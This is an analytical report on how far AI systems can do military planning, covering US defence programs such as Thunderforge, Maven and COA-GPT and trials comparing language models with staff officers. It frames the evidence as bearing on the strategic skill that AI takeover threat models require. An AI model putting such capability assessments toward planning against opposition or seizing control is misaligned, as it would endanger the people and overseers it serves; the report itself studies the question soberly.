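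A high share of automated jobs would still be some evidence that AI can do military planning. A system that can draft contracts, schedule a factory and analyse a company's accounts reads, calculates and writes much as a military planner does, so it would probably be of some use to a planning staff. But its performance in these jobs is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a capable enemy, which is the part of military planning that matters most for a takeover.

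Measures of exposure to AI also don't show how much work AI does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its categories do not estimate adoption or the replacement of workers. Two of the measures it uses count a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Suppose that such tasks take up 40% of a planner's hours and that AI halves the time for each. The planner still has to work 80% of the week. If AI later learned to do those tasks without help, the exposure figure would stay at 40%, because the tasks were already counted. The figure would therefore not reflect the change from an assistant to a system that can plan by itself.

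The Bureau also notes that all five measures treat a job as a bundle of independent tasks and ignore bottlenecks. In the relief example, software could compare the two roads in a second, but the headquarters would still have to wait for someone to check that the second road was passable.

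## Which defence programs use AI for planning?

Job statistics barely cover military planning, so the systems that armed forces have bought and built are better evidence of how much it uses AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has at least five programs that relate to staff planning. These programs do different work, although news reports often describe them all as AI for war planning.

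In Normandy, campaign planning covered the capture of Cherbourg, and tactical planning covered the crossing of the Douve. Targeting is narrower than either, and means choosing something to attack, such as one German gun battery, and the guns or aircraft to use. Campaign planning is the closest of the three to the strategic skill on the takeover lists, because it involves pursuing a distant goal against opposition. A system could choose thousands of targets well without being able to work out what hitting them should achieve.

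| US program | Main kind of work | What users get | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Campaign planning | Draft plans, simulated courses of action | Prototype at two commands |
| Agent Network | Targeting, battle management | Options based on new intelligence | Launched in June 2026 |
| Maven Smart System | Targeting, some logistics | Detected objects, proposed targets, summaries | In wartime use |
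| GenAI.mil | General office work | Text, including draft orders | In wide use |
| COA-GPT | Tactical planning | Courses of action on a map | Experimental |

### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge on 5 March 2025. It gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI software and training data. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril connects Scale AI's models to Anduril's simulation software.

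Thunderforge's first users are European Command and Indo-Pacific Command (now Pacific Command). DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists the planned uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Thunderforge is therefore meant for planning several levels above a division's plans cell.

Planning at that level takes a lot of data. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* mentions unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and ports can bear, stocks of ammunition and spare parts, and the latest locations of potential targets. Much of this sits in old computer systems that can't exchange data, so staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it before they can analyse it. DIU asked for software that would summarise the material, find patterns in it, draft plans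 and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks. These tasks make up most of the planning process, apart from the commander's approval.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a three-layer system. A planner types a request in ordinary language. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, turn the request into instructions for simulation software. The software runs the simulation, and the agents report the results to the planner. One of the system's first simulators is SAFE-SiM, built by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It models operations from the seabed to space faster than real time. Without the agents, a specialist has to set up each run and interpret its output, which can take days. According to Scale AI, this kind of modelling is often the first thing headquarters abandon in a crisis.

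In the relief example, a planner might ask what happens if a landslip closes one road. An agent would set up the run and report the delay. Another agent could then try variations, such as placing a repair crew near the slope, without being asked.

Scale AI expects such systems to run thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations. More runs help planners explore the uncertainties included in the model, but they don't correct its errors, because every run relies on the same model of the world. If the database gives the wrong capacity for a road, 100,000 simulations will repeat the mistake.

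Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which its headquarters and component commands face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, explained the plan in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The staff had used AI tools already available online in the first half, in April, and would add Thunderforge in the second half to run simulations and assess courses of action. Stephenson spoke the week before the second half began, so the interview is evidence of what the command intended, not of how well the plan worked.

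IEEE Spectrum, quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, later reported that the command had tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June. It described the project as at an early stage, with agents that criticise war plans and flag weaknesses human planners may have missed. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at DIU, warned that a language model can produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A physics-based simulation should catch that mistake, but it would be less likely to catch a plan that stations ships in the wrong places if they can all get there.

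In January 2026, Scale AI said that testing was still under way at both commands and that plans could not yet update themselves from live sensor data. By October, Breaking Defense was reporting that the two commands were using AI agents for mission planning and simulation through Thunderforge.

That report also included the claim that AI makes planning 36% faster, which Scale AI has promoted in more than one form. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the Breaking Defense item, has the fullest version. A "leading defense research organization" reportedly found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* repeats the figure for mission analysis but cites no source. An advertisement for the company's eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan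 36% Faster*, applies it to all "strategic and operational planning time".

The difference between mission analysis and all planning is large. Suppose that a headquarters has eight hours to plan and that mission analysis takes two of them:

36% of 2 hours ≈ 43 minutes, or 9% of the 8 hours

36% of all 8 hours ≈ 2 hours 53 minutes

A test with control groups is better evidence than a customer's anecdote, if it took place as described. But all three accounts omit who ran the test, how many teams took part and how quality was judged. They also don't establish that the teams were using Thunderforge. For now the figure is a vendor's report of someone else's test, and the narrower version, about mission analysis, is more credible.

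### Agent Network

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the US armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), the memo that set out the order, created seven "pace-setting projects". Each project had one leader and six months to hold its first demonstration with users. Agent Network was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Another project, Ender's Foundry, was to speed up military simulation.

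The department unveiled Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The first partners are Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The software comes from Palantir, a large data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose product coordinates AI agents. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

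The January description included campaign planning, but the June announcement does not. The announcement covers battle management, decision support and, above all, targeting. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Tucker (2026) also presented the system as a targeting tool in the Defense One article *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

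MeriTalk adds that the agents will recommend courses of action. The phrase can mean anything from a way to win a campaign to a choice of aircraft for one strike, so it doesn't show that the agents will plan campaigns. An agent can set out aircraft options for a strike in seconds once it has the data. A theatre-level plan can take up to two years by Scale AI's account, partly because many people have to agree on what it should achieve.

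The department may still be pursuing campaign planning. A launch announcement naturally focuses on what is ready, and Thunderforge already serves two of the three commands. But the January memo is evidence that the department wants AI agents to plan American campaigns, not that they do so now, and the launched product has yet to meet that ambition.

The memo also affects the other programs. Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a staff that has learned where one model tends to make mistakes may soon be working with another. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, and in context the word may refer to agreement between offices as easily as to the goals of AI systems. Either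 way, the instruction is to accept more risk in exchange for speed.

### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is further along than Thunderforge or Agent Network. US forces used it throughout the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it as a tactical platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

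The system takes in satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence. Computer vision software finds and labels objects that may be military targets, and users see them in a single interface. Another tool proposes which aircraft or weapons to assign to each target, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. The system has more than 20,000 active users, according to the same article, which also repeats a report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war.

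In the Iran war, the military combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude model. Together they suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). This widely reported use of AI is targeting. Someone had already decided to fight the war, set its purpose and chosen which kinds of target served that purpose. A long list of targets can speed up a campaign without improving any of those decisions, and if the campaign plan is poor, the faster strikes will hit the wrong places.

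Maven also helped with logistics, which is closer to staff planning. US Transportation Command transports troops and cargo around the world for the other commands. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the command moved data scientists from a separate building onto its operations floor when the war began. Operators brought them problems, and the data scientists had 24 hours to build a working prototype inside Maven. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, and the command still uses some of them.

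One tool searched incoming State Department cables for anything likely to affect transport, such as a country's restrictions on flights through its airspace. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours each morning, including how many movements had run late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the summary took about 15 seconds to produce and had previously taken a team of four or five people hours.

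The morning summary covers part of a running estimate. In the Army's fuel example, it would report how much fuel the brigade had left. The logistics officer's recommendation to request more and limit the advance until it arrived requires a judgement about what comes next. Samuelson's example includes no such recommendation, although the time saved may leave the staff freer to make one.

Palantir, which built Maven, has also shown software that does tactical planning. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises demonstrations that Wired had examined. In one, an analyst asks a chatbot about unusual activity in radar or satellite images, and the chatbot replies that the activity may be an armoured battalion. The analyst then asks for courses of action, and the chatbot suggests an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. These options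 can go to a commander for approval. Once the commander has chosen, the software generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

The sequence resembles a compressed version of the Army's planning process, but the company chose the situation for its own demonstration, and the demonstration skips much of mission analysis. All three options are ways of attacking the battalion, although a staff might first ask whether attacking it helps the mission.

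The model behind such a tool can change quickly. Claude was once the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network, but the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use. By May the department had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others for classified work. An evaluation of Maven with one model may therefore poorly predict how Maven performs a few months later.

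### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini in December 2025. Users type a question or supply documents, and the model returns text. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million of about three million military and civilian personnel had used it. That count includes anyone who has tried the service, whether to plan an operation or edit an email. Hegseth's memo also makes usage one of the measures that will decide future funding, so offices have a reason to encourage it.

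The most relevant example is the XVIII Airborne Corps, which used generative AI to produce corps and division operations orders for the Southern Command area, covering Central and South America, according to an unnamed Pentagon official quoted by the Washington Examiner. The official said the work took about six weeks instead of the usual nine to 12 months.

An order records decisions as well as instructions. If the usual nine months included analysing the mission and choosing a course of action, AI may have helped with those steps, or the corps may have already made those decisions and only needed the orders drafted. The official didn't say which, and no second staff did the same job without AI for comparison. There is also no assessment of whether the orders were as good as usual.

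Drafting alone could plausibly explain much of the saving. Scale AI says that language models already complete planning paperwork, such as warning orders and staff estimates, "with ease", and presents Thunderforge as an attempt at the harder task of developing courses of action. The company is selling the harder product, so it has reason to make this distinction, but the planning process supports it, because a staff can write a clear, complete order for a bad plan.

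### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, attempts that harder task at the tactical level. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, two researchers at the laboratory, introduced it in a 2024 paper, *COA-GPT*. They used an existing language model and supplied the military knowledge in the prompt, without training a new model. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The planner enters the mission, the terrain and the positions of friendly and enemy forces as text. The planner can also supply an image of the map.
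2. The prompt adds military doctrine, such as the standard ways of manoeuvring against an enemy, so that the model can apply it to this mission.
3. Within seconds, the model generates courses of action, each with a description of the overall plan and tasks for the units.
4. Software converts those tasks into moves in a simulated battle. The researchers used a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to represent military forces.
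5. A person reviews the plan and comments in ordinary language. The model then produces a revised version, which can go through the simulation again.

For the relief convoy, the prompt would contain details of the task and the roads, and the doctrine on moving convoys. If the first draft used both roads but made no provision for a landslip, a planner could type "keep a repair crew near the slope" and get a new version with a crew assigned to it. The plan would be better because the planner knew that the slope mattered. Tests of a system like this need to measure the quality of the first draft separately from that of the plan a person and the model produce together.

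The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, part of its largest series of experiments, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS, the US military's news and image service, describes a broader platform than the one in the 2024 paper. Leaders at several levels can now mark up a shared map to show the AI agents what they want, using an interface from Hyssos Tech. The laboratory added the interface because typed instructions convey intent poorly across a dispersed team. For example, an arrow on a map shows which side of a hill a unit should pass, which a sentence might leave unclear. Researchers can also replace individual components, including the AI model, without rebuilding the system.

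COA-GPT is still a testbed after more than four years of collaboration between the laboratory and the Army's command and control developers. Amar Marathe, its program manager, says that it equips soldiers with AI and does not replace them, but the next studies will examine how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which skills planners will need. The laboratory says it aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it published no timings or measures of plan quality with its account of the July trial.

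"Seconds" describes how long the model takes to write a draft. The staff must still gather the information for the prompt and check the output. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an article by an Italian Army major that pays particular attention to COA-GPT, lists faster operations, multiple courses of action and a lighter mental load on staffs among the benefits of AI. The lighter load is in tension with the other two benefits. If a model produces ten courses of action where the staff once had three, the staff has seven more to check, unless it lets the software do the checking as well.

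### China and NATO

China's armed forces are pursuing similar tools. A joint report by SCSP and the intelligence company Strider Technologies, quoted by Defense One in May 2025, found that Chinese AI companies were developing products for military decision-making and combat simulation. Some had already won contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Decision-making and combat simulation are two of Thunderforge's main functions, so Chinese planners may be getting comparable help. But a contract for "AI-assisted decision making" could cover a campaign planning system, a targeting tool or software for training officers, and it doesn't mean that any headquarters has a working system.

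Scale AI goes further and warns that China is racing to build "command brains" that would shorten the time American commanders have to decide, but its paper also urges the United States to adopt the kind of software the company sells. The procurement finding is firmer evidence, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the PLA is buying AI for decisions and simulation. It doesn't establish the level of planning involved.

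NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which trains the alliance's headquarters, has tested language models in wargames. It ran its first AI-enabled experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the organisers used AI in every part of the game at once to find out whether people and AI could run and play it together, and what the centre would need before using AI in its training and planning. The US Air Force tried its own wargaming tool, WarMatrix, in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that more than 150 people took part, including planners from allied countries. Both events used wargames to study concepts and methods, not to check a plan that a commander was about to approve.

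## How well does AI plan compared with staff officers?

The nearest thing to a direct contest between AI and military planners is the US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies had about two weeks to build planning tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each trial covered one kind of decision. The first, in April, covered which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Breaking Defense reported that the tools made decision-making seven times faster. The two later trials were closer to staff planning.

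### Generating options

In July, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target. This is targeting, not campaign planning, but it shows what happens when options cost almost nothing to produce. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with that of human crews:

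6,000 solutions ÷ 20 problems = 300 solutions per problem

One company's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. If a tool produced 300 recommendations and 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid. The tools ranked their recommendations, so nobody had to read every one, but a ranking helps only if it puts the invalid ones near the bottom.

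The errors were also hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude, of the team behind the trials, described them to reporters as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a tool that proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The weapon might suit the target on a clear day, so a planner would have to check the forecast to find the mistake.

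Reports of the tools' speed vary widely. The general said that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore delivered its full set 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated that it was 400 times faster per option. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* cites an Air Force statement that puts the gain at only sixteen-fold. These figures, like those for COA-GPT's drafts, exclude the time people need to check the output.

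In the third trial, in September, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain developed courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the operators' options. The operators typically took around 19 minutes. This is the best published result for AI against military personnel on a planning task.

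The director of the trials, Colonel John Ohlund, heavily qualified the result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and put the operators under time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered some of this under stress.

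The company with the 97% score had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its tool could use them. This preparation was legitimate, but a headquarters in a crisis would have to repeat it whenever the information changed. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for the human operators in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores, the number of options assessed, or a score for people working with the best tool, as the Air Force wants them to.

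Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. The infrared error in July had involved weather, so the later trial may have been easier for the tools in an area where they had struggled.

None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating COAs is one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Small error rates add up over that many steps. If a tool got each step right 97% of the time, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, then the chance of a plan with no errors would be:

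0.97^13 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

This is only an illustration, since real staffs correct errors as they go, but it shows why a score on one step can't be treated as a score for the whole plan.

In a 2026 experiment, the Air Force linked tools for three kinds of decision, which passed their results to one another. One captain said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). A later trial used more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Neither account gives a viability rate, so the published evidence on quality still comes from 2025.

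### A brigade that made its options by hand

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, an air assault unit, spent a year building language models into its staff work. In April 2026 it took them to a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, against a live opposing force. The staff chose not to use AI to develop courses of action, the task on which the Air Force's tools had done so well. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this was because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*).

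Three of the brigade's staff officers give a different reason in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They argue that a headquarters decides at this stage what matters most, where to concentrate its forces and how much risk to accept, and that those judgements belong to the commander and the staff. Improving the model would address Bell's objection but not theirs. The plans officer never asked the AI for a COA, so the brigade had nothing to compare with the plans it drew up by hand. Its decision is evidence of what experienced planners trusted in April 2026, but it doesn't show how well the AI would have planned.

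The brigade did use AI for most of the work around that step. The software extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Bell says it could do so in under half an hour. Once the staff had a concept, the plans officer described it to a transcription tool for about 20 minutes. Half an hour later, the AI had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order. The executive officer also had AI write awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

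Each of the brigade's three full orders took about 23 hours. The Army's one-third rule gives a headquarters a third of the available time to plan, so 23 hours is suitable for an operation 69 hours away. Bell said that battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours ahead, which left time to rehearse and add obstacles, and that the defence held. No similar brigade fought the same battle without AI, so it is unknown how much the software contributed to these results.

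The staff also caught errors in the AI's output: wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the relief example, where the landslip made the convoy one hour late, underestimating the travel time by an hour would have hidden the missed deadline. The officers don't say how often such errors occurred, or how many a tired staff makes without AI.

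### Mission analysis

Mission analysis involves more reading and less drawing on maps, and language models have done better at it. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, 14 students analysed a mission by the usual method while two others did it with AI. The pair built several AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, including one for intelligence and one that combined the others' results. The models were equivalents of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) puts the time at about five hours for the full staff and two for the pair, including an hour to set up the agents. In total working time the difference is larger:

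14 people × 5 hours = 70 hours

2 people × 2 hours = 4 hours

The AI team's brief was rated 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when slides that relied on maps and diagrams were excluded. Its problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The intelligence section scored 30%, because the agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw them. The brief also lacked risk assessments, which the experimenters blamed on gaps in the agents' instructions.

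"Equivalence" measures resemblance to the students' brief, not quality. The AI lost no marks for a danger that both teams missed, and it might not have gained any for finding one that the students had missed. The article doesn't identify who gave the ratings. One trial per method also isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from the ability of the two students.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring quality. It tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on writing mission analyses for ten invented crises. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Planning experts wrote 1,257 specific requirements, and another model checked the analyses against them.

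The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate fell as the answers became less explicit:

| Where the answer was | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58.1% |
| Spread over several documents | 49.0% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33.4% |

The models were good at listing the limits on an operation (72%) but poor at working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31%). About 60% of the failures were omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, for instance, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Briefs also contained three to five serious errors each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

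This result and the 90% from the staff college can both be true. A brief may closely resemble a student staff's work and still omit much of what an expert would want, because the student staff may have omitted it too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no officers write briefs, so nobody knows whether a real staff would score 50% or 90%. Experts also disagree about the grading. Four qualified planners judged 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, so a finding that language models alone fall short suits their employer, but they have published the documents, briefs and grades for others to check.

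Chapa and Cantu studied when planners at the Marine Corps's staff college chose to use AI. A small number of students had access to a language model during four of the five planning exercises in 2024–25. The article doesn't say which of several possible models the tool ran. Surveys and usage records showed that students used it mostly during mission analysis and when working outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing the role of a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students had jobs that matched their training, and those who consulted the AI often found that its output repeated what they already knew.

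Some students kept using the tool in the later steps and reported better answers there, perhaps because they were the ones who had learned to use it well. The trial measured students' use and opinions of the tool, not the quality of their plans, but its results suggest that how much AI helps a planning team depends on what the team lacks. That may also help explain the Air Force's result, since battle managers facing unfamiliar space and electronic warfare problems had a lot to gain.

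### Testing a plan

In a staff wargame, AI can act as the umpire that decides what each move achieves. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers at the Army staff college used it this way to test plans for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet, and an AI agent returned losses, new positions, fuel levels and points for the commander to decide. Language models reason poorly about space, so the staff had laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map to let the agent refer to places by code.

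Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that the two AI groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while teams using manual methods completed one or two. If the AI groups played separately, each averaged four and a half turns, slightly more than twice as many as a manual team that finished two. In the sixth turn, the AI agent spotted a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supply had missed. The organisers also say the AI groups identified 40% more risks and branches in the plan than the manual groups did.

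The officers had to correct the agent repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvos, stopped it from moving supply units without orders, and reminded it of the situation when the game exceeded its memory. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters, but 32 student officers had spent three days developing those plans and then corrected them with the agent's help. The organisers name the software but not the underlying model.

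In an earlier experiment at the college, with a model similar to GPT-4.1, the results depended on how detailed the instructions were. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the agent favoured the friendly side. For the second course of action, the staff ran two agents in parallel, and the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic results.

In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies attacked an enemy force of more than five to hold it in place. The agent left the friendly side with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. It turned out that the agent had assumed fully effective air and artillery support, whereas the officers had assumed much less without saying so. The staff ran the turn again with different support:

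| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* treats the reruns as proof that the agent's original logic was sound. The reruns show that the agent's answers changed in a sensible direction and followed from its assumptions. They can't show that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength, because nobody compared the figures with a real battle or an independent simulation. The clearest gain was that the staff discovered an assumption it hadn't realized it was making.

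### Ten battles, three models and six officers

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave AI models and officers the same questions. The models were OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all from early 2025. The officers were two new second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years' service and two colonels with more than 32. Each model and officer analysed ten battles, with names, dates and places removed so that nobody could simply remember the result. The tasks were to assess both sides, propose opening moves, adapt to an unexpected event and explain what had decided the battle.

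Two military annotators then checked each answer against about 30 facts, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The score, called F1, rewards stating the right facts and penalises false ones:

F1 = 2 × correct facts ÷ (facts on the list + all facts stated)

The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.874, followed by o3 at 0.865 and DeepSeek at 0.806. The captain's lead over Claude is equivalent to roughly one fact in 30. For example, if a list has 30 facts and two participants each make two false claims, the one who gets 25 facts right scores 0.877 (50 ÷ 57) and the one who gets 26 right scores 0.897 (52 ÷ 58). Claude took about 56 seconds per battle, and the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes.

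The officers were better at judging terrain and what troops could realistically do, while Claude was better at following a decision's consequences beyond the battlefield, for example into law and politics. These ratings came from experts who read the answers, and the study includes no significance tests.

Its scoring also has weaknesses. The list of facts rewards participants for explaining what happened, even though a planner might have found a better option that nobody tried. All nine participants picked the right winner in every battle, so that question did not help rank them. Some of the battles never happened, including a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany, so the "facts" about them had to come from the miniature wargame that supplied the scenario. The researchers ran each model five times and scored only the fifth run. They say they chose that run in advance,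 but also that they chose it because its reasoning was the most complete, which would favour the models.

### Why the results differ

| Test | AI's task | What the AI worked from | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, September 2025 | Options for single problems | Briefing that the best tool's makers had reformatted | Undisclosed |
| Air assault brigade | Extracting tasks, drafting orders | Division order and the staff's spoken plan | Undisclosed |
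| Staff college mission analysis | Mission analysis | Scenario and doctrine in a structured database | Similar to GPT-4.1 |
| Ten battles | Explaining a battle | Standard description of both sides | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
| MA-Bench | Mission analysis | Ten to twelve untidy documents | 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra |

Part of the difference comes from how the data was prepared. In the Air Force trial and the staff college experiments, people had put the information into a form the software could use. MA-Bench left in the gaps and contradictions, because noticing them is part of the job, and the models it tested often missed them. A commander deciding whether to rely on such a tool should ask who will prepare the data during an operation, when many of the reports conflict.

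Terrain also helps explain why the results differ. The brigade's commander, the staff college and the ten-battle study all found language models worse at reasoning about space than at working with text. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. The models' tactical decisions became much worse in complex terrain and when one side was far stronger. No officers took the test, so it doesn't show how much worse they would do in the same conditions. The weakness doesn't apply to all planning software. The Air Force's tools worked out aircraft routes and fuel in under a minute, and ordinary software can do those calculations without a language model. A language model connected to good mapping software might therefore plan much better than it would alone.

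The size of the problem also matters. The Air Force posed separate problems with known weapons and a stated intent, whereas a brigade's course of action has to fit hundreds of decisions together, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. The tests compared AI with battle managers working outside their specialty, students in training, and colonels with three decades' service, so "better than humans" means something different in each case.

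Some of these findings probably no longer hold for newer models. The one-fact gap in the ten-battle study is too small to rely on, given how much models have improved since early 2025. The staff college's missing maps were due as much to its agents' set-up as to the model, and larger models have eased the problem of memory running out during a wargame. MA-Bench shows improvement within model families. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.115 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

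Models' trouble inferring unstated conclusions has lasted longer. It appears in all the models in MA-Bench's main comparison, and giving five models more time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08, sometimes for the worse. Bell's complaint about three-dimensional space is harder to date, because neither account of the rotation names the models the brigade used.

### What no published test measures

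No published test has had AI write a full theatre campaign plan and then judged the plan by its outcome. MA-Bench covers one early step of planning. Li and colleagues cut large wars down to single engagements, so their test of the Chinese Civil War covers one campaign of 1945. The staff college game came closest in scale, but officers wrote the plans and the AI decided whether they worked.

Real campaigns could hardly provide a fair test of AI planning against human planning. Luck affects whether a plan succeeds, so the test would need many cases. If human plans succeeded 50% of the time and AI plans 60%, an experimenter would need nearly 400 campaigns planned by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Simulations can provide that many cases, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulations.

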